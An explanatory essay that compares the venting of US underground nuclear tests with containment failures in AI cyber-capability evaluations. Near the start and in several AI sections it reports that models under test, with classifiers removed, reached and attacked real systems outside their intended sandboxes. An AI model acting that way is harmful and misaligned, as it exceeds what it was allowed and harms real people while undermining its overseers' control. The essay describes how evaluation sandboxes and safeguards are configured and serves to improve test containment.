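# What the venting of underground nuclear tests teaches about containing dangerous AI capability tests

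## Why are nuclear devices and AI models tested inside a barrier?

Between 1957 and 1992 the United States exploded nuclear devices underground, mostly at a desert site 65 miles northwest of Las Vegas, and tried to keep the radioactive products in the rock. AI developers and government institutes now run tests in which a model attempts something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network, inside an isolated computer environment. Both kinds of barrier have failed. The Baneberry test of 1970 sent radioactive material as far as the Canadian border, and in 2026 models under test at several organisations reached and attacked real systems. AI testing is a far younger field, and the people working in it may be able to use what nuclear testers learned over 35 years about why barriers leak.

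### How nuclear testing went underground

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 1,054 American tests from 1945 to 1992, including 28 joint tests with Britain. Of these, 839 took place underground, 210 in the atmosphere and five under water. In the early years nobody tried to contain the radioactive products. Crews fired devices on towers, dropped them from aircraft or hung them from balloons, and let the wind dilute the products. The working principle was "the solution to pollution is dilution", according to James Carothers, who ran the test programme at the Livermore weapons laboratory and later interviewed his colleagues for the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Caging the Dragon* (1995).

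It worked badly. In 1951, a snowstorm brought down fallout (radioactive particles that settle out of the cloud) from one of the first Nevada tests on Rochester, New York. In 1953, the authorities told the people of St. George, Utah, to stay indoors for a morning while the cloud from a test called Harry passed over.

Bravo was a hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6,000 kilotons and got 15,000, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) The weather forecast was also wrong, so the fallout landed where the planners had not expected it. It gave 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness and exposed 236 Marshall Islanders. Within five weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt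 to testing.

Public alarm was one reason to change methods. A reason that gets less attention is that the testers' own staff had to walk onto contaminated ground to collect the data, and fallout from one shot delayed the next. Bob Campbell, a test director at the Los Alamos laboratory, told Carothers that radiation readings near the towers were much higher than anything in Utah. His crews reduced the contamination a little by laying asphalt around the tower bases, so that the fireball would suck up less dirt, and by spreading boron to keep the soil from becoming radioactive.

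In 1956 the physicist Edward Teller and his colleague Dave Griggs proposed testing underground, and estimated that 1,000 feet of earth would be enough for a one-kiloton explosion. The first American underground test, Pascal-A, took place in July 1957 at the bottom of a 499-foot hole that the crew had left open. Blue fire shot hundreds of feet into the night sky. Campbell recalled that the ground nearby still had only about a tenth of the radiation a surface test would have left, and his team counted that as a success.

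Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in a tunnel on September 19, 1957, was the first test that engineers designed to stay completely underground. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's chapter *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the test was meant to keep radioactivity out of the atmosphere and to find out whether instruments could still collect the information the designers wanted. Rainier met both aims. A sealed explosion that nobody can measure is worthless as a test, so every later containment plan had to leave some way for the data to get out.

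### The 1963 treaty

Negotiations for a test ban began in 1955 and lasted eight years, mostly because of disagreement over how to verify one. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 and started again in September 1961. The success of underground testing helped break the deadlock. President Kennedy recognised that the United States could go on developing weapons using only underground tests, so a ban on all other tests would hinder its weapons programme little. The Soviet government had reached the same view of its own programme. The two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963.

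The treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the text published by the National Archives, permits underground explosions only if no "radioactive debris" from them turns up outside the borders of the state that conducts them. Once the treaty took effect, a bad enough leak could put the United States in breach of international law.

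Carothers points out that "debris" in the clause might mean any radioactive product, or only particles that settle on the ground. Under the second reading, a seep of noble gases would not break the rule, however large it was, because the gases disperse in the air and never settle. A violation is also nearly impossible to prove if no instrument across the border detects anything.

### What the tests were for

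More than 90% of the underground tests took place in vertical drill holes, and most of those were for developing new weapons. Designers learned how a device had performed from signals sent up cables to trailers on the surface, and from samples of once-molten rock, which crews collected by drilling back down to the explosion site. Tunnel tests, which were rarer and more expensive, exposed warheads, missile nose cones and whole satellites to radiation from a nearby explosion to see whether they would survive a nuclear war.

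A smaller group of nuclear tests, the safety experiments, comes closest in purpose to the AI tests. Every nuclear weapon contains ordinary chemical explosive, and the experimenters wanted to confirm that an accidental detonation of that explosive would not set off a nuclear explosion.

### What an AI capability test looks like

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful. Its results help a developer decide what safeguards the model needs before release. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a common form called capture the flag, named after the exercises that train human security experts. The testers give the model a fictional scenario, for instance that it works for an invented company. They tell it to break into another machine on the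 network and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag, but they don't prescribe a method. The model then works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and choosing its next step, often many times over. If it finds the flag, the testers know that it can carry out an attack of that difficulty.

Anthropic began running such tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges called Cybench, and has since added harder ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, uses simulated networks built to resemble real ones, which it calls cyber ranges.

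Testers usually switch off some of a model's safeguards. A model on public sale comes with monitoring for misuse and with classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests. If those stayed on, the tester couldn't tell whether an attack failed because the model lacked the skill or because a filter blocked it. AISI's *Incident Report* gives this as the reason for disabling the filters, since the institute wants to know the most a model can do. Some tests remove more safeguards than others. In the Anthropic evaluations that went wrong in 2026, the models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful acts. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

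With the safeguards off, containment depends more on the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the test runs. A sandbox restricts which files, machines and networks the model's commands can reach. It typically has two borders, one between the model and the tester's own systems and one between the model and the public internet. Outbound access means any network path across the second border, whether direct or through another service. A tester can close one border and leave the other open. AISI used virtual machines (simulated computers running on a real one) to keep its agents away from the rest of its infrastructure, but deliberately gave them internet access. It did so partly to let them download tools and partly because a human attacker would have that access too. In most of Anthropic's evaluations, the environment has no internet connection, at least by design.

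### Building the barrier before the test

People test a nuclear device or an AI model because they do not know exactly what it will do. But they have to build the barrier before the test, and how strong it needs to be depends on the result.

In 1956 Al Graves, who led nuclear testing at Los Alamos, asked his colleague Bob Brownlee to work out what a fireball would do underground. Nobody yet knew how large a cavity the explosion would open or how deep it had to be to stay contained. Brownlee had usable data on how only four materials behave under extreme pressure: aluminium, uranium, air and water. He adjusted the numbers until they described an imaginary substance that he called Nevada Test Site dirt. He later said that the calculations taught him how to think about the problem, but that nobody should have trusted the figures.

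What a wrong guess could do became clear on October 14, 1958, with a safety experiment called Neptune. The designers expected no nuclear yield at all. Gerry Johnson, who directed the tests for Livermore, said that they had told him ten tons was the absolute maximum, so his team planned the tunnel for ten tons, with about 100 feet of rock between the device and the nearest point on the slope outside. Neptune gave 116 tons, broke through the hillside and left a crater. For AI testing it is perhaps the most instructive of the early failures, since the experimenters were checking for a danger that they thought they had already ruled out, and they had sized the barrier to match that belief. (Livermore afterwards wrote Neptune up as a cratering experiment.)

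Engineers later became more careful and set the depth of burial by the maximum credible yield, the largest explosion they thought a device could physically produce, which was often well above the yield they expected. This allowed for uncertainty about the device, but the ground was uncertain too. The Office of Technology Assessment judged the programme safe on the whole, but it described every containment analysis as resting on samples, estimates and simplified models of the earth, and noted that testers had learned most of the known hazards from experience.

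Anthropic says that safety tests come before release because the developer does not yet know what the model can do. It adds that running a model without its usual safeguards is safe only if the containment holds. AISI's account shows that a barrier can become inadequate even when nobody changes it. The institute had weighed the risk of open internet access for earlier models and accepted it, but admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models grew more capable.

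### What counts as a failure

In underground nuclear testing, a venting is a prompt, massive, uncontrolled release of radioactive material, driven out of the ground under pressure by steam or gas. A seep is a slow, low-energy release that only radiation instruments can detect. Both can be containment failures, but that term has its own official meaning. Carothers, who also chaired the panel of experts that reviewed each test after Baneberry, remarked that containment is "whatever someone in the appropriate position of authority says it is".

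Under the panel's charter, a test counted as successfully contained if ordinary instruments picked up no radioactivity beyond the test site and nothing escaped unexpectedly within it. Anything else was a containment failure. This standard is a good deal stricter than the treaty's, because the edge of the test site is much closer to the explosion than the national border is, and because the charter covers radioactivity, which plainly includes the noble gases.

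The definition is generous, though, because it leaves out planned releases. After some tunnel tests, the operators deliberately released radioactive gas so that they could recover their equipment. They filtered and diluted the gas first and waited for favourable weather. Drilling back for samples also released small amounts. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 54,000 curies of radioactivity reached the air between 1971 and 1988. About 42,500 of those, nearly four-fifths, came from planned operations like these and so did not count as failures. The exclusion is defensible, because a timed and filtered release is less dangerous than an uncontrolled one. But most of the tunnel releases became necessary because some part of the system protecting the experiment had broken, so the number of official containment failures understates how often individual barriers failed.

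In AI tests, the equivalent event is a model's actions reaching systems outside the intended test. Whether this was planned matters here too. AISI stresses that its models did not escape their sandbox, since the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose. That is accurate, but containment still failed because AISI did not plan for its agents to use the connection against real people.

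### When a nuclear lesson applies

Nuclear testing and AI testing share the terms "leak", "escape" and "containment", so it is easy to find parallels between them but hard to know which are meaningful. A nuclear lesson applies to AI testing only if the same mechanism causes the failure in both.

Nuclear tests left two kinds of crater in the Nevada desert that look alike to a casual visitor. A throw-out crater forms when an explosion hurls the earth above it into the air, as the Neptune test did. A subsidence crater forms afterwards, when the underground cavity cools, its roof falls in and the collapse works its way up to the surface. The Department of Energy's glossary notes that the two mechanisms are totally different. A throw-out crater means that the explosion broke through the surface, while a subsidence crater commonly appears above a test that stayed contained, so judging containment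 by the presence of a crater would give the wrong answer for a great many tests.

The opposite mistake is to describe the mechanism so loosely that everything matches. "The designers overlooked something" is true of almost every accident and doesn't suggest how to prevent the next one. A useful check is whether the same repair would work in both places. Nevada's engineers learned to avoid water-saturated clay, which is too weak to contain an explosion, but that lesson doesn't help anyone repair a computer network. They also learned to seal a finished tunnel, pump in a tracer gas and look for it outside before they fired anything. Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that checking every route to the internet before an evaluation starts would have helped expose the problem sooner. In both cases people believed that a path was closed, and the repair is to test that path.

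## How did rock and steel hold in an underground explosion?

When a test went well, the explosion sealed itself in. Rock that the blast had pushed outwards sprang back and pressed tightly around the cavity, and most of the gas cooled back into rock or water. Concrete and steel only had to block the escape routes that people had made: the drill hole or tunnel, the cables and, in many tunnel tests, a pipe straight from the bomb to the instruments.

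### From the first microsecond to the collapse

A nuclear device releases its energy within a microsecond. According to *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the pressure inside it reaches several million pounds per square inch, and the temperature can reach 100 million °C. Within tens of milliseconds, the metal canister and the nearest rock vaporise. The resulting bubble of steam and gas pushes the surrounding rock outwards and opens a cavity. The amount of gas is roughly fixed, so its pressure falls as the cavity grows. After a few tenths of a second, the pressure just balances the weight of the rock overhead, and the cavity stops growing.

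By then the shock wave has travelled well ahead. It crushes and cracks the rock near the cavity. Farther out it only squeezes the rock, which recovers, and the wave travels on through the earth like an earthquake's waves.

After a few seconds, molten rock collects in a puddle at the bottom of the cavity and begins to harden into glass, which traps most of the radioactive products. When the pressure of the cooling gas can no longer hold up the roof, the cavity collapses, and a column of broken rock called a chimney grows upwards from it. The collapse usually comes within a few hours of the test but can take months. The chimney stops rising when loose rubble has filled the space or when it meets rock that can bridge the gap. Otherwise it reaches the surface and leaves a subsidence crater.

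Much of this knowledge came from digging into the Rainier test site. Gary Higgins, a Livermore chemist, recalled in the Defense Nuclear Agency's interviews that the drillers had heard rumours of steam at thousands of pounds per square inch, so they let the drill turn for days without pushing it. When they broke through, they found no high-pressure steam. Five months after the explosion, the hottest rock was at 94°C, the boiling point of water at that altitude (Johnson, Higgins and Violet, *Underground Nuclear Detonations*, 1959).

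One core contained glass beads shaped like hanging drops. They could have formed only in an open space, so the cavity must have stood empty for a while. From radioactive isotopes in the beads, Higgins's group worked out that this lasted between one and a half and four minutes. The water dissolved in the glass showed that the pressure in the cavity had been about 45 bars (45 times atmospheric pressure), close to the pressure exerted by the overlying rock.

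### Why the gas stayed down

For more than a decade, testers had no physical theory of why underground tests didn't all blow out, and spoke of a "mystical magical membrane" that held the gas in. The gas was at high pressure and the shock had just cracked the rock around it, so it should have split a path to the surface.

The theory depends on the rebound. After the shock wave passes, the outer rock springs back towards its original position and presses inwards on the rock around the cavity, which the explosion has permanently deformed. This leaves a shell of tightly compressed rock, called the containment cage. As long as the stress in the shell exceeds the gas pressure, existing cracks close and new ones can't open. Norton Rimer, who modelled explosions for the contractor S-Cubed, was amazed that anyone thought this mystical. Civil engineers had long known that if you bend a beam too far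 and then remove the load, some stress stays locked inside it.

Sandbags from the Rainier test gave physical evidence for the cage. Before the test, workers filled them with loose tuff, a soft rock made of volcanic ash, and stacked them in the tunnel. Afterwards the tuff was so hard that the re-entry team needed pickaxes to get it out. Higgins said his colleagues couldn't reproduce this hardening in the laboratory with a passing shock alone, and he came to think the rebound had caused it.

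An experiment called Puff and Tuff gave a more direct test. Scientists from the Sandia laboratory set off 256 pounds of ordinary explosive in tuff and piped the hot gas outward so that it could act on the rock farther from the charge. Bob Bass had calculated where the cage should be. When the team dug back in, they found no cracks within one cavity radius of the cavity wall. Past that point, a crack black with explosion products ran up and down as far as they could see. Bass thought this was very good evidence for the cage, although he conceded that digging the tunnel had altered the stresses before the explosion.

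The cage has never fully explained how the gas is contained. Carothers wrote that its influence on any particular test was a matter "more of opinion than of demonstrable fact", and one Sandia scientist doubted that it forms reliably in alluvium, the loose sediment of the valley floors. Other things also hold the gas back.

Pores in the rock help contain the gas. If a crack starts from the cavity, gas leaks through its sides into the pores, and the pressure in the crack falls. Meanwhile, the weight of the overburden, the rock above, squeezes the crack shut, and the gas soon becomes too weak to extend it. Nevada's rocks have a lot of pore space. All the steam from a 150-kiloton explosion below the water table would fit, once condensed, into the pores of a hemispherical heap of alluvium 200 to 300 feet high.

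Cooling also helps contain the explosion. When the roof falls in, cold rock condenses the steam, removing the main force that could drive radioactive gas upwards. In this respect a nuclear explosion is easier to contain than a chemical one. Higgins pointed out that a pound of high explosive leaves roughly a pound of gas, which stays gas. Most of the vapour from a nuclear explosion is rock, which solidifies again as it cools.

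However, some gases do not condense. Carbonate minerals give off carbon dioxide when the explosion vaporises them, and water reacts with the iron in the device and its equipment to make hydrogen. Small quantities of these gases stay in the pores of the chimney, but large quantities can keep pushing radioactivity upwards after the steam has condensed, so the planners looked at how much carbonate, water and iron would be near the explosion.

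Strong rock matters much less to containment than one might expect. Many tests stayed contained in alluvium, which has almost no strength when unconfined. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* treats strength as a concern only in extremely weak material, such as water-saturated clay.

*The Influence of Clay and Water in Rocks on Containment of Underground* (Rimer, 1977) seems to conflict with that. In its computer calculations, the stress in the cage depended very strongly on the strength of the rock, and was far lower for the weak, wet clay at Baneberry than for ordinary Nevada sites. But enough pore space or depth can make up for a poor cage and prevent a leak. The risk of a leak arises when the rock is weak and its pores are already full of water.

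### How deep was deep enough?

Before Rainier, geologists already used a formula that linked the cover an explosion needed to the weight of the charge. They used it during the 1956–57 high-explosive tests in Nevada, which Cattermole and Hansen describe in *Geologic Effects of the High-Explosive Tests in the USGS Tunnel Area*. The first rule for nuclear tests came after Rainier and set the depth in feet at 300 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. The rule uses a cube root because the energy spreads through a volume, so an explosion needs about eight times the energy to affect rock twice as far away in every direction.

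Rainier was poor support for the rule that a scaled depth of 300 was enough, because it was more than twice as deep as the rule required. Scaled depth is a test's depth divided by the cube root of its yield, which allows a comparison between large and small explosions. Johnson and colleagues put Rainier's at 670, and *Some Effects of Underground Nuclear Explosions on Tuff* (Wilmarth, 1959) put it at 690. The next few tests were also deeper than necessary, because it was more convenient to dig farther into the mesa. One of them, a 5-kiloton test called Logan, stayed contained at a scaled depth of about 485.

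Blanca, on October 30, 1958, was the first real test of the rule. Johnson and colleagues gave its yield as 19 kilotons. The device lay 835 feet from the nearest point on the surface, which was on the slope of the mesa, and 988 feet from the ground directly above. Using the shorter distance, its scaled depth was about 310. (The contractor's report, Edgerton, Germeshausen and Grier's *Blanca*, has a yield of 23 kilotons, which would make it 294.)

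About 15 seconds after the detonation, the slope broke open. The collapse had reached the surface almost at once, whereas Rainier's cavity had stood for at least a minute and a half before its roof began to fall. A radioactive cloud rose about 1,000 feet. Johnson and colleagues estimated that 0.3% to 0.5% of the radioactivity came down nearby. Two months later, according to Wilmarth, all the pinyon and juniper trees in an area around the vent were dead.

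The planners responded by adding "a few hundred feet" to the rule. Johnson and colleagues suggested in 1959 that a depth of 400 times the cube root of the yield would probably contain everything in tuff, and 400 later became the usual multiplier. There was also a minimum depth of 600 feet. A statistical study had found that, at the same scaled depth, tests at 600 feet or deeper were about half as likely to seep as tests at less than 500 feet. Small explosions therefore had to be buried deeper than the cube-root rule required.

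Under the later rule, an 8-kiloton device is buried 800 feet deep. The cavity's radius is about 55 feet times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. The cube root of 8 is 2, so the radius is about 110 feet, which leaves about 690 feet of rock between the top of the cavity and the surface. The first rule would have left about 490 feet.

| Yield (kilotons) | Depth under the first rule (feet) | Depth under the later rule (feet) | Cavity radius (feet) |
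|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 600 (the minimum) | 55 |
| 8 | 600 | 800 | 110 |
| 27 | 900 | 1,200 | 165 |
| 125 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 275 |

The figure of 55 also comes from Rainier and is approximate. Higgins remembered Rainier's cavity as 55 or 56 feet in radius, but the formula gives 66 feet for a yield of 1.7 kilotons.

Holes cost more per foot to drill as they got deeper, and below the water table, at roughly 1,600 feet, they needed a watertight lining. Higgins thought the rule was too cautious for very large explosions and that a megaton test would be safe at half the depth the programme had used.

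Designers used the maximum credible yield in the formula. If they expected 8 kilotons but couldn't rule out 27, they would bury the device at 1,200 feet instead of 800. Because depth increased with the cube root of yield, planning for more than three times the yield required only 50% more depth.

Basing the depth of burial on the maximum expected yield protects against an unexpectedly large explosion only if that maximum is right. Neptune, a 1958 safety experiment, would have passed the later rule. Its designers allowed for ten tons, for which a multiplier of 400 gives 86 feet, slightly less than the cover it had. Its actual yield required 195 feet. The 600-foot minimum would have been more than enough, although it was set for reasons unrelated to doubts about yield.

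Depth also does not prevent leaks into a badly sealed tunnel. The Evans test was fired 840 feet down, the day before Blanca. It yielded only 55 tons, and its scaled depth was about seven times Blanca's. The rock above it held, but the stemming failed and radioactive products poured into the tunnel.

### Filling the hole

Stemming is the material that fills the hole or tunnel after the device is in place. In a drill hole, the crew typically poured in layers of coarse gravel and fine sand, with solid plugs at intervals. Los Alamos repeated a pattern of 50 feet of gravel, 10 feet of sand and an epoxy plug, while Livermore made its plugs from a sandy gypsum concrete. The plugs forced gas out of the hole and into the surrounding rock, where the pores could absorb it.

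Plugs also had to hold up the stemming above them. If the chimney stopped partway to the surface, everything in the hole could drain into the space below. This happened in the 1968 test Scroll. The crew had put in one cement plug, within the zone that collapsed. The loose stemming ran out, leaving an open hole to the surface, and the test leaked. Cliff Olsen, a containment scientist at Livermore, said nobody at the time knew how high such a collapse was likely to go.

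Filling the hole with gravel was difficult because the gravel could jam partway down and fall later, tearing the cables. Experimenters lost some measurements if a data cable broke, but a broken firing cable left them with no way to set off the live nuclear device at the bottom of the hole.

Gas could also escape along the cables. A typical test had between 50 and 250 of them, some more than an inch and a half thick. Gas could enter the broken end of a cable and travel hundreds of feet inside its jacket, or travel through the gaps between cables in a bundle. On the Pod test, a sensor in the cable bundle well up the hole recorded about the temperature of steam. Many of the small leaks of the 1960s came out this way. For a long time the standard remedy was to go back after the shot, cut the leaking cables, stuff the ends into the top of the hole and pour quick-setting cement over them.

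Before a test, later crews blocked each cable internally so that gas couldn't flow along it, and they spread the cables apart at each plug so that the plug material could seal around every one. Billy Hudson of Livermore argued that a hole had a real barrier only where the crew had blocked everything across it, including the cables. A long stretch of dense stemming achieved little if an unsealed bundle of cables ran through it.

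The plugs sometimes interfered with the measurements. Concrete gives off heat as it sets, and on two tests in the 1960s the heat softened the cables and caused problems. Olsen's explanation was that the stemming designers and the electrical engineers knew little about each other's work, and nobody was looking at both.

On the whole the later method worked well. In about half of the drill-hole tests, all the radiation stayed below the first plug.

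### The pipe in the tunnel

Tunnel tests were harder to contain because the experimenters wanted a clear path from the explosion to their equipment. For the Rainier test, engineers curled the end of the tunnel into a spiral so that the shock wave, cutting straight across, would crush the tunnel before the debris could get round the bend. They added 13 feet of sandbags and a steel door. About an hour before the shot, an adviser told the test director, Gerry Johnson, that he doubted the sandbags would hold. Johnson went ahead, partly because he feared that a delay would mean losing the test. The containment worked perfectly, and Johnson admitted that his team later became overconfident.

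Later tests of military equipment needed a straight pipe to carry radiation from the nuclear device to a test chamber 1,000 feet or more away. The pipe widened from a few inches at the device to typically about 10 feet at the chamber, and it held a vacuum to imitate outer space. The radiation traveled at the speed of light, well ahead of the hot gas and debris, so engineers had to close the pipe after the radiation passed and before the gas and debris arrived.

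Some early designs did this badly. The 1968 test Hupmobile had a vertical pipe to the surface with metal rings at almost every joint. The rings were there only to improve the measurements, by keeping stray radiation from bouncing off the walls. The flow from the explosion tore them loose and carried them to the top, where they jammed all the valves. The ground shock had squeezed the bottom of the pipe shut, but after about 25 seconds the gas burst through and set fire to the building that housed the experiments. Crews later recovered some 1,600 pounds of twisted rings.

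By the 1980s the standard tunnel design had three nested "vessels", each meant to contain the explosion even if the others failed. The first, made up of the pipe and its surroundings, protected the experiment. The second protected the rest of the tunnel for reuse. The third served only to keep radioactive material out of the atmosphere.

Plugs of concrete or strong grout, 10 to 30 feet thick, separated the vessels. The second vessel's plugs could withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch and 1,000°F (about 540°C), and the third's could withstand half as much. Gas that leaked from the first vessel into the second would have room to expand, which was supposed to lower its pressure and temperature to levels the plugs could withstand. A gas-tight door at the tunnel entrance gave some further protection.

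Inside the first vessel, everything had to close in less than a second:

- Within 0.03 seconds, high-pressure gas slams two sets of heavy doors across the pipe. The doors of the first set are forged aluminium, 12 inches thick. The second set is similar but gas-tight.
- Between about 0.03 and 0.05 seconds, the ground shock crushes the pipe near the device. Weak grout around the pipe flows into the gaps and forms a solid plug.
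- By 0.2 seconds the cavity has stopped growing and the containment cage is in place.
- At 0.75 seconds a door weighing up to nine tons, hinged at the top like a toilet seat, finishes swinging down under its own weight.

These doors were mainly meant to protect the equipment. They held back the first rush of gas and debris while the pipe was being crushed and the cage was forming. The crushed pipe and the cage provided most of the containment.

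Before each test, the crew checked the sealed tunnels with tracer gas at a pressure of 2 pounds per square inch. This would reveal a forgotten gap or a bad seal that didn't appear in the drawings. It could not show how the seals would behave after an explosion had shaken them or at hundreds of times the pressure, or whether the pipe would close, since the explosion itself had to crush it.

### Three tests in which the hardware failed

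The Camphor test, on June 29, 1971, followed a very successful test called Cypress. Jerry Kennedy, who directed both for Sandia, called the plan for Camphor "maybe, more daring". He said the team used less stemming than in Cypress because the earlier tests had convinced them they didn't need so much.

The ground shock did not fully close Camphor's pipe. After about ten seconds, gas began to leak through the stemming and wear it away. Microphones in the tunnel recorded a faint hiss that grew within seconds to something like the noise of a train. Half a minute after the shot, people in the control room were congratulating one another. At one minute, the radiation monitors behind one barrier after another went off the scale.

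Kennedy inferred that the gas got around the first big plug through a crack nobody had known about, then crossed into a parallel tunnel and hit the plug that the instrument cables ran through. When he walked in long afterwards, he found a clean hole where the cables had been. The flow had crumpled more than 1,000 feet of pipe into 200 or 300 feet.

The gas-tight door at the end was the only barrier left. On many nights before the test, the team had closed it, raised the pressure behind it and squirted soapy water on the surrounding wall to look for bubbles. They kept finding leaks and injecting grout. Kennedy had suspected that this was a waste of money, but he later believed that it had saved them. The door leaked slightly but held, and instruments detected radioactivity only on the test site. The leak checks had made the last barrier good enough, although they could not have prevented the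 failure of the pipe that was supposed to close.

Misty Rain, on April 6, 1985, was the only tunnel test after 1970 without all three vessels. The tunnels contained more than 4 million cubic feet of open space, so the designers decided they could leave out the second vessel. An early burst of energy came down the pipe and stopped the first set of doors a couple of inches short of closing. The hinged door had swung only a fifth of the way down when the ground shock bent and jammed it. A small amount of radioactive material escaped along the pipe and seeped into a neighbouring tunnel. The operators later released the gas deliberately.

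Leaving out the second vessel meant there was one less barrier when the doors failed, but it did not cause either door to jam. Nothing escaped to the atmosphere by accident. Byron Ristvet, who helped inspect the tunnel afterwards, concluded that the test had come very close to disaster. He thought that large blocks of rock had happened to shift across the tunnel and trap the stemming, both in this test and in some earlier ones, and that this luck had hidden a weakness in the design.

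Ristvet said he predicted the next failure, at Mighty Oak, about six months in advance. He told the Defense Nuclear Agency that the rock at the site would probably not shift in time. But a repair would cost more than the equipment at risk, so he advised the agency to go ahead and hope. This is his own later account, and it concerns the loss of equipment, not a release to the public.

In the Mighty Oak test on April 10, 1986, excessive pressure broke the closure system near the device, and then both sets of fast doors failed. The plug of crushed pipe and grout also gave way, opening a path from the cavity into the tunnel. The hinged door had closed properly, but it was exposed to 2,000°F and 1,400 pounds per square inch, and it was designed for no more than 1,000°F and 1,000 pounds per square inch. After 50 seconds, a piece about six feet across broke out of its middle. The stemming squeezed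 through the hole, and radioactive material passed from the first vessel into the second and then into the third, which held.

The experimenters still got about 85% of the data they most wanted, but they lost equipment worth about $32 million. Twelve days later, operators began a planned release of the gas in stages, so Mighty Oak did not officially count as a containment failure.

The three vessels had protected the atmosphere, but the doors in the first vessel had not worked as separate barriers. They stood one behind another in the same pipe, so a single flow could damage them all. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several barriers. Barriers that can fail this way protect less than their number suggests.

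The testers never agreed on what started it. Bass was certain that a change to the pipe was the cause. The designers had removed a component near the device but left in the heavy section of pipe meant to support it, and he believed iron from this section flew down the pipe and hit the first doors just as they met. Dan Patch, who modelled tunnel tests, gave more weight to the waterlogged rock, the weaker grout and a pipe that widened more steeply than earlier ones. He thought a small leak had grown by wearing away the stemming, as on Camphor. Ed Peterson, another containment specialist, said an expert committee had studied the test in great detail without identifying a cause. Sandia later made the doors faster and about four times as strong. Patch thought this might be enough, but he wasn't sure.

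## How often did underground tests leak, and why did the geological predictions fail?

American underground tests released about 25.3 million curies of radioactivity into the air before 1971, but only about 54,000 from 1971 to 1988. (A curie is the amount of material in which 37 billion atoms decay every second.) More than half of the early total came from three tests in 1962, when the United States was still exploding devices in the open air and nobody worried much about leaks from underground. The largest later leak, Baneberry in 1970, happened because the testers had misjudged the ground. Several smaller leaks followed, mostly because of other mistakes.

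### The American record

The figures in this table come from *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*.

| Source of the release | Curies |
|---|---|
| Des Moines, 1962 | 11,000,000 |
| Baneberry, 1970 | 6,700,000 |
| Platte, 1962 | 1,900,000 |
| Eel, 1962 | 1,900,000 |
| 26 other tests, 1958–1970 | 3,800,000 |
| **Total before 1971** | **25,300,000** |
| **All tests, 1971–1988** | **54,000** |

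The reforms after Baneberry explain only part of the fall in releases, because so much of the early total dates from 1962. But containment did improve a great deal. The 26 smaller leaks released an average of about 146,000 curies each, nearly three times as much as all the tests from 1971 to 1988 combined.

A one-kiloton explosion above ground releases about 10 million curies, so all the underground leaks before 1971 released about as much as two and a half such explosions. The open-air tests in Nevada released about 12 billion curies. In the Defense Nuclear Agency's history, James Carothers had a reservation about such comparisons, because an explosion in the open releases everything that fission produces, whereas rock and stemming hold back some products more than others, so the mixture that leaks out is different.

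The most complete official list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological effluents released from US continental tests, 1961 through 1992* (1996), covers tests from September 1961 to the end of American testing in September 1992. It includes 433 tests that released some radioactivity, 52 of them with releases beyond the test site. The United States carried out 839 underground tests, so releases followed about half of them, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same tests. The 433 include releases from later work, such as drilling for samples, so the figure is not a count of containment failures. Carothers, whose history came out three years after the last test, counted only four containment failures since Baneberry.

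### How 126 releases became four failures

From 1971 to 1988, radioactivity reached the air after 126 tests.

| Type of release | Tests | Curies (approximate) | Official failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment failure | 4 | 10,950 | Yes |
| Late seep | 4 | 680 | No |
| Planned ventilation of a tunnel | 10 | 36,850 | No |
| Work on a drill hole after the test | 108 | 5,500 | No |

Leaving out planned releases removed 118 of the 126 tests from the count. The 108 releases from work on drill holes, such as sampling gas or cementing up the hole, averaged about 50 curies each. Nearly all the radioactivity from the ten tunnels came from Mighty Oak, the 1986 test in which the doors gave way. Its ventilation released 36,000 curies, two-thirds of everything that reached the air in those 18 years and more than three times as much as the four official failures combined.

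Another four tests leaked unintentionally but still did not count. Gases that don't condense can drift up through pores in the rock for days or weeks after a test, until a fall in air pressure draws them out at the surface. Under the review panel's charter, such late releases were "not unanticipated". In the version Carothers quoted, an unexpected release on the site counted only if it came within 24 hours of the test.

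The Tierra test of 1984 leaked 600 curies in this way, while Camphor, an official failure, released 360. The comparison is rough because the figures for the failures are as of 12 hours after the explosion, and those for the seeps are as of the time of release. Counting the late seeps would raise the number of uncontrolled leaks from four to eight, out of more than 200 tests.

These leaks posed very little danger to the public. Someone who had stood at the edge of the test site for every test after Baneberry, always where the radioactivity was highest, would have received in total as much radiation as from 32 extra minutes of natural background.

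### What went wrong at Baneberry

Before 1970, planners paid much less attention to the type of ground than they did later. Billy Hudson of Livermore said they basically relied on the density of the rock overhead. They didn't need to consider its strength separately, because the Nevada rock they were used to was also strong enough to help contain an explosion.

There had been at least one warning, in December 1961, when a test called Gnome, near Carlsbad, New Mexico, leaked from a tunnel in layered rock. Wendell Weart, a Sandia geophysicist who went back in afterwards, found that the growing cavity and the energy in the pipe had pushed the ground apart along the boundaries between layers. Gary Higgins, who also went in, saw that steam had bypassed the gas-tight door by following a clay seam about a foot above the tunnel roof. For the next test at that site, engineers planned a sloping tunnel,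 so that no single layer would run from the device to the rest of the tunnel. They never carried out that test, and the problem rarely came up in the Nevada rocks they used afterwards.

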